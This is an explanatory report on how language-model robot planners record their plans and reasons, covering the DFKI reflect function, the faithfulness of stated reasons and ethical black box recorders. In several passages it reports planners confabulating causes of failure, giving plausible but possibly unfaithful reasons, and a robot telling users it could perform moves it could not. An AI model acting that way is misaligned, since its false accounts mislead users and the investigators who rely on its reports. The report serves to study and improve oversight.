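# Structured Introspection of Language-Model Planning in Robots

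## How language models plan for robots and what can be recorded

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Since about 2022, roboticists have used these models to decide what a robot should do next. The model receives an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the milk in the basket", and breaks it into steps the robot can carry out. Together, the model and the robot form an embodied agent, an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world or in a simulation of it. Household robots, factory humanoids and self-driving cars are all examples.

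Part of the planning happens in words, which an operator can store and read later. Structured introspection builds on this by having the agent report its plan and reasons in a fixed form while it operates, so that people and programs can inspect the report. A decision record combines these reports, in time order, with the agent's instructions, sensor readings, calls and movements. How much of the agent's behavior people can explain from the record depends first on how the language model connects to the motors.

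### Three ways to connect a language model to a robot

A skill is a ready-made robot action, such as "navigate" or "pick", that a planner can call by name with parameters. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot movements. Some VLAs, called reasoning VLAs, write text about the scene and their plan before they output movements, while others write no text.

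| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What exists as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that calls skills | Instruction, list of skills, feedback after each step | The next skill to run, or code that runs several | Plan, calls, and any feedback in words; nothing inside a skill |
| Reasoning VLA | Camera images, instruction | Written reasoning, then movements | Instruction and reasoning |
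| VLA that writes nothing | Camera images, instruction | Movements | Instruction only |

Much of the skill-calling loop's present form comes from *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google's robotics group. Earlier planners wrote out their steps assuming each would succeed. *Inner Monologue* added the result of each step to the prompt. The language model picks a skill from a library of skills with short descriptions, the robot runs it, and other software turns the outcome into a line of text that the model receives before it picks again. That text could be a yes or no from a success detector, a list of visible objects, or a person's answer to a question from the model. The language model needed no extra training, only a few worked examples in its prompt. In the simulated tabletop version, the lines followed a set order, with labels for the robot's action, the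 scene and the robot's "thought". The researchers were trying to improve performance, but by the end of a task the prompt was also a rough decision record.

In 120 trials by Huang and colleagues in an office kitchen, a planner without feedback completed 30.8% of its tasks, and one with success and object feedback completed 60.4%. The difference was largest when the experimenters deliberately made skills fail. Under that condition, the planner without feedback completed none of the drawer tasks, while the one with feedback completed 44.4%. People supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so the trials provide little evidence of how the feedback loop copes with a poor object recogniser. Huang and colleagues also report that the planners sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills on objects that were not there.

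Even this wordy system made part of each decision outside the text. In the kitchen, a separate learned function estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from the robot's current position, and those estimates helped determine which skill ran. The system never passed them back to the language model, so the prompt shows the chosen skill and the "thought" but not the estimate that may have decided the choice.

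Newer planners can call other models and take in more than text. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a Google model that plans a task and can call a VLA, or any function a developer supplies, to carry it out. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026), a survey, describes renewed interest in planners that write whole programs combining perception tools with motor routines. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card for a later model in the same line as ER 1.5, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the output. The language models of 2022 received only text, so saving the prompt saved everything they had received about the scene. For a planner that takes video, a complete record also needs the frames. Some systems instead give the planner a state snapshot, a summary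 of the world as facts or predicates, which is easier to store but may omit details of the scene.

A reasoning VLA writes text before it generates the robot's movements. In the example of the milk and the basket, it might first list the objects on the table, describe where the milk is and write that the arm should reach left. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model then generates the movements with the trace as one of its inputs. The camera images are usually inputs too, so the network may be able to find the right movement without using the trace.

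A VLA that writes nothing leaves the least to read. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, give the general form of such a policy (a policy is the rule or network that turns observations into actions):

$$a_k \sim A(\cdot \mid P(o_k, \ell), o_k, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction and $o_k$ is what the robot observes at step $k$: its camera images and readings of its own position. A large module $P$ processes both, and a smaller action module $A$ then produces $a_k$, a short run of movements. The robot carries out the first part of that run before the network computes the next one. All the intermediate results between $\ell$ and $a_k$ are arrays of numbers.

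Text can also come from a separate model that observes the policy. Zhang and colleagues added a constant error to every motion command in a simulator, and the policy alone then succeeded in 9% of episodes. They gave a general-purpose AI model recent camera frames and a table of commanded and actual motion, and had it answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields held the direction and rough size of the error, whether the robot was doing the requested task and, where necessary, a corrected instruction. With a policy trained to use this advice, success rose to 87%. Each call took about eight seconds, during which the robot stood still. The JSON is easy to store and quite informative, but it contains the observer's diagnosis of the policy rather than the policy's own reasons, and a record that confused the two would be misleading.

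### Robots in November 2026

These robots are already being tested outside the laboratory. On 10 November 2026, Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* what Google DeepMind calls its most capable VLA. A Chinese news report by 宋 (2026), *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, describes the factory trial, in which Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers, with a success rate of 96%. The companies describe the trial as a proof of concept and have not disclosed the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error for the success rate.

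Gemini Robotics ER followed the overall task, and Gemini Robotics 2.5, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, moved the arms and hands. If the robot dropped the wrong bracket into a container, the ER model's text could show whether it had specified the wrong part. If it had specified the right bracket but the hand picked up the one next to it, the explanation lies in the VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page advertises robots that "think and then interact" with their surroundings, but it is unclear from this phrase whether the thinking is text that a plant operator could store.

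General language models with no special training for robots are also starting to control them. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs. Each had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the files it had written, such as notes, code and skills, before facing ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Results were very uneven across tasks: Astra was perfect on the toy piano and the abacus, while all the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

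This is close to the best case for record-keeping because everything that carries over from practice is a file that a reviewer can open, and a reviewer can trace a movement back to the line of code that commanded it. It is harder to determine why the model wrote that line.

### Events, stated reasons and internal computation

An episode from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the kinds of evidence available. A user asks for the milk, but the robot mishears the request as an instruction to fetch the cream cheese. After two short runs of movement, the observing model, which has the user's actual request, generates a report that the robot is reaching for something the user did not ask for, along with a new instruction to pick up the milk and place it in the basket. The robot retraces its movements with the gripper open, starts again and delivers the milk.

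Much of this consists of *events*: the instruction about cream cheese, the camera frames, the commanded and measured motion, the call to the observing model, the new instruction, and the reversal. An ordinary log can record all of them, and other evidence can confirm or contradict them. The entries can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that their success detectors sometimes reported successes that had not happened and sometimes missed real ones, so an entry reading "pick succeeded" is reliable evidence of the detector's output but weaker evidence that the robot picked up the milk.

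The observing model's remark about the wrong object is a *stated reason*. The log records that the model wrote the remark and when, but it does not prove that the remark explains the new instruction.

The *internal computation* is the set of numbers that both networks produce while turning images and text into an answer or a movement. An operator who runs the network can in principle save these numbers, but they are unlabeled. An operator who rents a model over the internet normally doesn't receive them. Researchers use the term "latent reasoning" for intermediate steps that a model carries in these numbers and never writes down.

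The evidence needed depends on the question. The events are enough to explain why the robot went for the cream cheese, because the instruction named it. The robot changed course because it received a new instruction, and the stated reason offers an explanation of that instruction. Nothing was written about why the hand approached the carton from the side, so only the internal computation could explain it.

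### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

A stated reason is plausible if a person who can see the scene finds it sensible. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose a robot picks up the milk and its trace reads "the user asked for milk, which is on the left". This reason is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the policy would have taken whatever stood on the left, even after a request for butter. A faithful reason can also sound implausible. For example, "I reached left because the target was usually there in training" might accurately describe why the robot reached left.

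Some explanations are plausible because they are written to fit an answer already given. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) had a language model write explanations for a library of example tasks. For each task, the model received the request, the scene and the options already marked as correct, then explained why those options were correct. The paper calls the results "post-hoc rationalizations". They may explain very well why an option suits the request, but they cannot describe how the model chose it, since the answer came first. This does no harm when the explanations serve as worked examples for later prompts, which is how Liang and colleagues use them. In a decision record, under the heading "reason", the same text could mislead readers into thinking it described how the model made its choice.

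A policy can also fail to follow text placed directly in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues appended corrections such as "push right, slightly" to the prompt of a strong policy whose motion commands carried a random error. Adding the corrections lowered success from 42% to 16%, but the policy moved the same way whichever correction it was given.

An intervention test checks a stated reason by editing the reason or the scene, holding everything else fixed and measuring how the action changes. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that deleting a reason and seeing the robot perform worse would prove little. Replacing "left" with "right" and checking whether the hand changes direction is more informative. Their remedy uses the same principle: during training, they paired the same scene with different corrections, each with its own matching movement, so that the network could succeed only by using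 the text. After this training, opposite corrections produced opposite movements.

### Other meanings of "introspection"

Roboticists already use "introspection" in other senses. *Introspection for Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, by Paudel, uses it to mean a robot assessing its own performance. After a trip through an unfamiliar building, the robot uses the data it collected to calculate the lowest navigation cost that another strategy could have had. If even that cost is too high, the robot rules out the strategy without trying it. The method outputs a cost and a choice between strategies, and Paudel reports that it cut average navigation costs by 5 to 11%.

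Liang and colleagues mean something else again by "introspective planning": a planner estimating its own uncertainty. Asked to "bring me that soda" with a banana, a bag of chips and a can of Coke on the counter, the planner lists candidate plans, writes out its reasoning and gives each plan a confidence $\hat{f}$. A statistical method called conformal prediction then decides which plans to keep. On $N$ earlier tasks where the user's intention is known, it computes one minus the confidence in the intended plan. It takes $\hat{q}$, the value at the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil / N$ quantile of those scores, and on a new task keeps every plan $y$ for which

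$$\hat{f}(y) \geq 1 - \hat{q}.$$

If new tasks resemble the earlier ones, the set of plans kept contains what the user wants with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. With $\hat{q} = 0.85$, the set includes every plan with a confidence of 0.15 or more. If only one plan remains, the robot acts; otherwise it asks the user. Liang and colleagues point out that a set of Coke, Sprite and an apple can satisfy the guarantee and still lead to a silly question. The guarantee also doesn't cover the written reasoning, which could be unfaithful in every case without affecting the coverage.

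In structured introspection, an agent reports its plan and the reasons for it in a fixed format while it works, as in a robot system from the German research centre DFKI. The report can also include a confidence score or a cost estimate, but an operator can't learn from either one why the robot is, for example, reaching for the milk.

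## A robot planner that reports its own plan

In the DFKI system, the language model reports its plan by calling a function, just as it calls "navigate" or "pick". *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci et al., 2026) describes the system and seven experiments with two robots. Mobipick, which has a wheeled base and one arm with a two-finger gripper and a camera at the end, carries tools between tables indoors. Valdemar drives between points in a garden and scans plants. The researchers also published their prompts, so readers can see how much of the reporting was scripted.

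### From a spoken command to a robot skill

Speech recognition software turns the user's words into text. The router, a small language model, then classifies the text as either conversation or an instruction that requires action. It sends questions and small talk to a chatbot, and instructions to the planner and executor, which runs on OpenAI's o3. This is a reasoning model, meaning that it generates intermediate text before each output. OpenAI keeps that text hidden, so the robot's log doesn't include it. When the planner stops, another model, the goal completion critic, checks the log and decides whether the planner should continue.

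OpenAI trained o3 to keep calling functions until a task is finished, and Lima and colleagues use that behavior unchanged. The order of the planner's steps comes mostly from the prompt, and no program fixes it. The prompt, which DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record* reproduces in full, describes the robot's body and sensors, lists rules and permitted skills, and gives 18 worked examples, each a sequence of calls with the values they return. In the usual cycle, the planner writes what it is about to do and why, requests the current state of the world, runs one skill and checks whether anything unexpected has happened.

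### The four functions

| Function | What the planner supplies | What comes back | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reflect` | A few sentences of text | "ok" | None |
| `act` | The name of one skill and its parameters | "success", a failure message or, for "listen", the user's words | The robot moves, looks, speaks or listens |
| State snapshot | Nothing | Facts such as "multimeter_1 is on table_1" | None |
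| Event check | Nothing | Events since the last check, or an empty list | None |

The `act` function has a strict schema, which defines the fields a call must contain and the values they may take. It allows only two fields. The first is one of eight skill names: navigate, move arm, perceive, pick, place, insert, listen or speak. The second is a list of text parameters whose meaning depends on their order. In strict mode, OpenAI guarantees that the model's arguments will fit a supported schema, so the planner cannot call a skill outside these eight. Lima and colleagues credit this restriction with keeping the robot safe when users asked for impossible things.

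A call can fit the schema and still be wrong. In one of the worked examples, the planner's call to place a multimeter lists the object and then the table, but a later call to place a relay lists the table first. Both calls are valid lists of strings, but at most one order can be right. In three other examples, the planner calls "drive", which is not among the eight skills. The schema would prevent o3 from copying that mistake, but not from reversing the parameters. To catch reversed parameters, the system relies on the robot's software to raise an error, which goes back to the planner so it can correct the call.

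Ordinary software, not a language model, produces the state snapshot. *A Physics-Based Simulated Robotics Testbed for Planning and Acting Research* (Lima, Günther and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works on Mobipick. The robot stores the last known position of every object it has seen, and decides whether an object is on the table by comparing the space each occupies. If someone moves the object while the camera is pointing elsewhere, the old fact remains in the snapshot. The planner's prompt therefore includes rules never to trust the snapshot fully and to look at an object again after driving and before picking it up.

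Some facts never appear in the snapshot. Mobipick cannot sense whether it is holding something, so the planner has to track that from its earlier calls. A `reflect` entry such as "the multimeter is in my gripper" may then be the only explicit statement of an assumption that the next several movements depend on.

### A call that changes nothing

Lima and colleagues describe `reflect` as a way to output structured introspection for debugging and evaluation. It doesn't move the robot or fetch information, and it returns "ok" in every worked example that shows a return value.

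The `reflect` call can still affect what the robot does, because a language model generates each output from all the text it has received and written so far. Once the planner has written that the robot has moved and the screwdriver's stored position is no longer accurate, that sentence becomes part of the input for the next call, which makes calling "perceive" a natural continuation. The researchers therefore treat `reflect` as both the planning step and the reporting step. They acknowledge that *Inner Monologue* used written "thoughts" for the same purpose. In their own version, the thought goes inside a function call, which suits recent models because they are trained to call functions.

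The same design exists outside robotics. Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" function for customer-service tasks. The function only adds the model's thought to the log, and Willison, in *The "think" tool*, remarks that it "does nothing at all". On a set of simulated airline tasks, the model succeeded 37% of the time without the function and 57% of the time with both the function and a prompt that included examples of how to think about such requests. The function helped less without those examples. No run used the examples without the function, so some of the gain may have come from the prompt alone. Anthropic now recommends the model's built-in reasoning over the function in most cases.

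There is no equivalent measurement for Mobipick because Lima and colleagues report no runs without `reflect`. In slides from April 2026, they plan to remove parts of the prompt, such as its heuristics and its list of past failures, and measure the effect on success, but they do not mention removing `reflect`.

The introspection also has little structure. Each entry has a label and a place in the sequence of calls, so a program can easily find every `reflect` entry and the skill call that followed it. But the content of each entry is a single string of free text, with no fields for the options the planner considered or the facts it relied on. Anyone who wants to know whether the planner considered the power drill has to read the text.

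### Why skills return their results as text

Suppose the planner calls "pick" and the screwdriver stays on the table. The arm may have had no collision-free path, the stored position may have been out of date, or someone may have pressed the emergency stop. If the call ended without giving a reason, the planner would still have to generate a next step, and it could easily write that the screwdriver had slipped, since nothing in its input would contradict this. The invented cause would then be part of the input for later steps, and the robot might adjust its grip when it should have looked at the table again.

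Lima and colleagues call this confabulation, and they consider explicit feedback critical for attributing failures correctly. Their software searches the robot's application logs for the reason a skill failed and returns it as a short message, for example that the grasp was infeasible or the position unreachable. Their argument for these messages is convincing, but they did not test it by running the planner without them.

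The messages also have gaps. "Unreachable" may accurately describe the arm's calculation even when the underlying fault was a bad estimate of the object's position. A "success" from "pick" cannot be based on a direct check of the grasp, because Mobipick lacks software to detect whether an object is between its fingers, according to the chatbot's prompt in DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record*. Although the planner's prompt has rules for what to do after a failure, every movement in its 18 worked examples succeeds. One example includes an emergency stop, but none has a `reflect` entry that explains why a skill failed.

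### How the critic tells attempts from talk

Sometimes the planner explained how to do a task and then stopped without moving the robot, even though it could have done the task. Lima and colleagues added the goal completion critic to catch these cases. The critic receives the user's goal and the planner's log, including the reflections, snapshots, skill calls, events and results.

The critic's prompt, also in DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record*, separates substantive actions, such as navigating, perceiving and picking, from superficial ones, such as speaking and listening. The critic must judge by the whole log, never by the planner's claims alone, and return one of three fixed sentences, which mean that the goal has been achieved, that the planner made a serious attempt and should stop, or that it should continue. If the user wants the multimeter on table 2, and the log contains a detailed plan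 and a spoken announcement of success but no "pick" or "place", the critic should return the third.

The critic has no functions of its own, so it can't check the table itself. It depends on snapshots that may be out of date, and if the goal was to pick something up, no snapshot can confirm success. Its evidence also includes the reflections, so a fluent but mistaken explanation of why the robot was stuck could make the critic more likely to conclude that the planner had done its best. Lima and colleagues give no figures for how often its verdicts were right. They describe the critic as reporting the cause when a task fails, but none of the three sentences in the published prompt has a place for one, so that explanation has to come from the planner.

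### The screwdriver and the power drill

In the second experiment, the user asked Mobipick to "pick any tool I can use to screw with" when a screwdriver and a power drill were on the table. Lima and colleagues describe what happened in prose, so the log entries below are an illustrative reconstruction based on the format of the published prompt.

| What happened | Call | Illustrative log entry |
|---|---|---|
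| The command arrives and could mean more than one tool | `reflect` | "Any tool for screws will do. I need to see what is on the table." Returns "ok" |
| The robot looks at the table | `act`: perceive | "success" |
| The planner requests the facts | State snapshot | The screwdriver and the power drill are on table_1 |
| The planner chooses | `reflect` | "The screwdriver is lighter, so I will pick it." Returns "ok" |
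| The planned grasp would hit the table, and the user presses the emergency stop | `act`: pick, screwdriver | A failure message |
| The planner learns of the stop | Event check | "emergency_stop_triggered" |
| The robot waits | `reflect` | "The arm cannot move until the user releases the stop." Returns "ok" |
| The user releases the stop and the planner tries the screwdriver again | `act`: pick, screwdriver | No success, because the user steps in |
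| The planner receives the user's correction | Event check | The user says: "I'd prefer the power drill" |
| The planner changes its plan | `reflect` | "The user wants the drill, so I will leave the screwdriver." Returns "ok" |
| The robot picks up the drill | `act`: pick, power drill | "success" |

The planner chose the screwdriver even though its prompt lists that tool as hard to grasp. Lima and colleagues attribute the choice to a commonsense preference for the lighter tool. That is plausible, but the prompt also includes warnings that the drill is heavy, makes the box too heavy to carry, and can slip out of the gripper when the robot raises its arm to look at a table. The planner may have been responding to those warnings, to a general association between "screw" and "screwdriver", or to the order of the objects in the snapshot. An intervention test could help distinguish these explanations.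 Researchers could keep the scene and command the same, change the prompt so that the screwdriver was the heavy tool, and see whether the planner switched to the drill, but nobody has reported doing so.

Lima and colleagues' slides present the choice of the screwdriver as a success in handling ambiguity. In the paper, the same choice leads to a grasp that would have driven the arm into the table.

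The log would also omit why the user pressed the emergency stop, which is the most important fact about it. The user saw that the arm was going to hit the table, but the planner received only an event with no reason attached. Once the stop was released, the planner tried to pick up the same screwdriver, which was reasonable given what it had received. An investigator who had only the log would not learn about the near-collision unless the failure message happened to mention it.

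### The other six experiments

In two other experiments with Mobipick, the planner was inconsistent about checking whether its information was still current. Told to put the multimeter in the box and bring it to table 2, the robot usually did so in a sensible order, but it sometimes set the box down without checking for free space. It also made unnecessary trips, finding both objects before going back to pick up the first. In a longer test, the robot had to bring every object to table 2. It used the box to carry several at once, collected a bleach bottle that the prompt didn't mention, and resumed work after a tight cable on the arm triggered the emergency stop. It put the box on table 2 without looking again, which worked because the table still had plenty of room, but at the end it drove back to table 1 to check that nothing was left.

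The remaining Mobipick experiment appears to be the most impressive, but the planner may have been given the solution. The robot had to move a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2. To look at a table, Mobipick has to turn its arm in a way that would tip the multimeter out, so it needed to inspect table 2 before fetching the box. It did, and Lima and colleagues present the result as evidence of planning ahead. However, the prompt published by DFKI ends with a list of past failures, and one of them describes this same task, with the same two tables and the multimeter in the box, and gives the correct order of steps. If the planner had that list during the experiment, it only needed to follow those steps, and a `reflect` entry explaining the detour would have sounded like foresight whether or not it had the list.

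The three Valdemar experiments took place in simulation, after about a day of work to adapt the system. In the first test, the robot scanned five points in the garden without problems. In the second, the researchers started the battery at a low charge and made it drain quickly. The planner interrupted the mission, sent the robot back to its shelter to charge and then resumed the route. Nobody had specified how full the battery should be, so the planner charged it to 80% in some runs and to 90% or 100% in others.

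The battery test also revealed a more serious limitation, which is that the planner can check for events only between skills. If the battery becomes low just after a long drive begins, the robot keeps driving, possibly away from its shelter, until the drive is over. A log of the calls would record when the planner detected the low battery, which could be well after the charge had dropped. Fixing this would require either letting other software cancel skills while they are running or breaking long drives into shorter ones.

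Even between skills, the checks were irregular. The planner's prompt forbids, in capital letters, checking for events twice in a row, and the list of past failures repeats the rule. The planner still sometimes made several checks in quick succession, and changes to the prompt did not fix this.

In the last experiment, users gave Valdemar impossible commands. It refused to fly to Paris, explaining that it couldn't fly and that Paris was outside its area. It also refused to do a somersault, but then offered to drive in patterns that it couldn't perform either. The fixed list of skills kept this from becoming dangerous, because no skill on the list could carry out the offer. But the list didn't stop the robot from telling users false things about its own abilities.

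All seven experiments were demonstrations. Lima and colleagues do not report success rates or the number of runs, and they did not measure whether the `reflect` entries were accurate. The work will soon be difficult to repeat exactly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for Agent Builder, which the group used to configure its agents, and Forkast reports that o3 will leave OpenAI's API on 11 December. After that, a follow-up study would need a different planner model, and the old results may not apply to it because the system was very sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

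### What a reflect entry is evidence of

A `reflect` entry is a stated reason, so the log shows only that the planner wrote it and when. The function accepts any text, and no software compares it with the snapshot before it or the skill call after it. The planner can also skip `reflect`, since the schema for `act` doesn't require a reflection first.

The prompt also strongly influences what the entries look like. The worked examples contain many short first-person remarks that lead to the next call, and o3 is good at continuing a pattern. Some of these remarks draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. In one example, the robot announces which table it has chosen, the event check returns an empty list, and the next reflection is that the user must be happy with the choice, although the user may not have heard. In another, the robot carries a loaded box to table 2 and the reflection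 is that it will have to place the box "blindly", although it had driven to that table a few steps earlier to look for free space.

The example closest to the screwdriver episode involves an emergency stop. The robot asks the user to release the stop, the next event check returns an empty list, and the planner writes that the user has released it. But Lima and colleagues define the event check as returning events since the last check, so the list would also be empty if the user had done nothing and the stop were still on.

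With this example in its prompt, the planner could produce a sensible-sounding entry about an emergency stop by changing a few words, so an operator couldn't tell from the entry whether the model had worked out what the stop meant. The planner's calls before and after the entry are better evidence. In the screwdriver episode, after the planner received the event, it called no skill that moved the arm until the user released the stop.

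## What a decision record must contain

In the screwdriver episode, the DFKI log would show that someone pressed the emergency stop, but not why. Anyone reconstructing such an episode starts with the questions that *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) lists for every accident investigation: what happened, why it happened, and how to stop it happening again. A planner's stated reason is relevant to the second question, but an investigator can judge it only by comparing it with the other entries in the decision record.

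### The evidence behind one decision

The record should contain the instruction both as audio and as the text that speech recognition produced, because a speech recognition error can explain a whole episode. It should also contain the planner's full prompt, because without it nobody can tell whether Mobipick's detour to table 2 showed foresight or was copied from the prompt. Storing a prompt version number with each decision is enough if every version of the prompt is kept on file. The record should also include the model's version, since a supplier can release a new model under an old name.

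The state snapshot must record when software assembled it and when a sensor last confirmed each fact in it. The second time usually matters more. Without it, a reader can't tell whether "multimeter_1 is on table_1" was confirmed a second ago or an hour ago.

The record must also contain the stated plan and the call, with every parameter labeled so that readers can tell, for example, which one is the object and which is the table. If other software reduces the arm's speed or grip force before the robot moves, the record must include both the requested values and the ones that reached the motors. The result should include the message returned to the planner and, separately, any direct measurement, such as how far the gripper closed, because a "success" message can be wrong.

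The record must give the time and source of each human intervention and, if possible, the reason for it. People often supply the reason afterwards, so the record should also show when they wrote it.

These times are useful only if the clocks agree. A robot's camera, arm and planner may run on different computers, and the planner may be in another country. Suppose an arm movement is recorded as starting at 12.1 seconds and the emergency stop is recorded at 12.4 seconds. If the two clocks could be half a second apart, nobody can tell whether the arm started before or after the stop. Engineers can synchronise clocks over a network, but some error remains, and the record should include the size of that error.

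Finally, a decision record must link each action to the entries it relied on. Software can link a call to everything in the planner's input at that moment. These links are reliable, and they can rule out an explanation that cites a fact missing from the input. But the input may contain hundreds of entries, and the links don't show which ones mattered. The planner can list the two or three entries behind its choice, which is much easier to read, but that list is another stated reason and could be unfaithful. A good record keeps both the software's links and the planner's list, and labels them differently.

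### A blind placement

In the illustrative record below, a user tells a mobile robot to put a multimeter on table 2. The robot looks at the table, drives away to fetch the multimeter, comes back and puts it down. While the robot is away, a colleague leaves a mug on the table.

| Entry | Time | Content | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05.0 | Instruction: "Put the multimeter on table 2." Prompt version, model version and settings | None |
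| 2 | 10:02:40.3 | Camera at table_2: no objects. Image saved | 1 |
| 3 | 10:04:52.6 | Call: `pick`, object = multimeter_1. Result: "success" | 1 |
| 4 | 10:05:30.1 | State snapshot: table_2 is clear, last seen 10:02:40.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 10:05:31.4 | Stated plan: "Table 2 is free, so I will put the multimeter there." | 1, 4 |
| 6 | 10:05:32.0 | Call: `place`, object = multimeter_1, surface = table_2 | 4, 5 |
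| 7 | 10:05:41.8 | Result: "success". Gripper open | 6 |
| 8 | 10:05:44.0 | User presses the emergency stop. Comment added at 10:09: "It knocked a mug off the table." | 7 |

The snapshot was only 1.9 seconds old when the planner made the call, so a record that kept only the snapshot's own time would look fine. The fact inside it was much older:

$$\text{age} = t_{\text{call}} - t_{\text{last seen}} = 10{:}05{:}32.0 - 10{:}02{:}40.3 = 171.7 \text{ seconds}$$

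The links back from entry 6 lead to the snapshot and then to a single image, which the camera took before the robot left to fetch the multimeter. The robot did not look at table 2 again before placing the multimeter there.

A simple program could find this problem by tracing every `place` back to the last observation of the surface and flagging any observation that is too old. Reading the stated plan would not have revealed it, because entry 5 is plausible, agrees with the snapshot, and may even be faithful. The acceptable age depends on the room. Three minutes might be fine in a locked laboratory at night but too long in a busy workshop.

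A decision record must separate the text that the planner received from anything the logging software added. Here, it is unclear whether the planner received the words "last seen 10:02:40.3" or the logging software added them afterwards. If the planner received them, it placed the multimeter despite having the warning. If it didn't, it had no warning, and the engineers should change the snapshot.

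### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed an equivalent for robots that would continuously record sensor readings and internal status. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* summarizes the idea, adds "key decisions" to the list, and proposes that the law should require the recorder in every robot.

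*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The box holds one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one index, and as many records of the robot's operation as will fit. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behavior.

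An operating record can include motor commands and actual positions, battery level, touch and infrared readings, sound clips, camera images, the user's commands and the robot's replies. The draft suggests saving movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, images every ten seconds, and commands whenever they arrive. The placement in the illustrative record took just under ten seconds, so a recorder with these settings would have saved about five arm positions and perhaps one image. These might show where the arm went but could easily miss the mug falling.

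The draft also has a decision field, which holds a four-digit code and an optional reason in words. In its example, a small wheeled robot turns left and the field contains code 0020 and "obstacle detected". The manufacturer chooses what each code means. Apart from times, a size count and a checksum, every field in the operating record is optional, so a robot could comply without recording any decisions.

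A reason field works well for a robot with hand-written rules. Winfield's example in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) pairs a command to turn left 40 degrees with the reason "avoid obstacle right". If the programmer puts the code that saves this reason inside the rule that turns the robot, the reason will be faithful, because the robot can't save it without following that rule. A language model's explanation would fit in the same field and look just as authoritative, but nothing in the code would ensure that it reflected how the model made the choice.

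The draft has no standard fields for a prompt, a language model's version, a state snapshot or links between entries. Manufacturers could put these in a field reserved for their own use, but they would then not be in a common format. The draft does have separate fields for the robot's clock and the recorder's clock in case the two differ. Even so, its own sample log has a time out of order. A "Run" command sits between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but has the time 08:40:27.1, the same as an earlier "Halt". This is presumably a typing error, but an investigator who sorted the entries by time would conclude that the user had told the robot to halt and to run at the same instant.

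In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield calls the draft incomplete and mentions working recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO. RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, then tested how useful such records are by staging mock accidents for investigators who had not seen them happen. In July 2022, volunteers acted out an accident with Pepper, a humanoid care robot that followed a predefined program, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it. In June 2023, in a scenario that included a software virus, investigators used witness statements and recorder data to find out why a girl's toy robot dog had started to misbehave.

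Winfield and Webb's team describes the third exercise, from February 2024, in much more detail. A warehouse worker, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton that supports the arms. He got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell. Later, while Paul was lifting boxes alone, one fell on his face. The recorder saved 12 values once a second: readings from muscle sensors, the device's decisions based on those readings, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

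Because of a fault on the day, the recorder captured nothing from the muscle sensors. The data showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague, but without the muscle readings the investigators had low confidence in that conclusion. They had high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because every value dropped to zero as Paul fell. Winfield and colleagues call this evidence unambiguous. Yet a row of zeros could also come from a broken recorder, as was noted in the debriefing, and the team now recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working.

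The investigators also found the raw data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. They thought reading it before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions, but warned that logs can be misleading because they "tell only part of the story".

These exercises are good evidence that people can use recorder data alongside witness statements, but weaker evidence of how much the recorder adds, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The investigators also had no written reasons to assess, because Pepper followed a fixed program and the exoskeleton's decisions were muscle-driven.

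### Newer formats for AI agents

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, designed a record for robots whose planner can call skills. In their system, the planner only proposes actions. Separate software, which they call the governance layer, checks each proposal against a set of rules, may change or block it, and watches the robot while it moves. At the end of each action the layer saves a session trace:

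$$\tau_t = \text{Trace}(q_t, e_t, \Omega_t, i_t, o_t)$$

The proposal $q_t$ consists of a skill, its parameters and metadata such as a confidence score or a priority. The term $e_t$ is the action as the layer launched it, with the final parameters and the rules in force. The record also contains the sensor and controller reports $\Omega_t$, any intervention $i_t$ and the outcome $o_t$.

The most useful feature is the separation of $q_t$ from $e_t$. In one of the paper's examples, the planner proposes a grasp and the layer approves it with less force and a lower speed because people share the room. If the robot then dropped the object because its grip was too weak, the trace would show that the reduced force came from a rule, not the planner.

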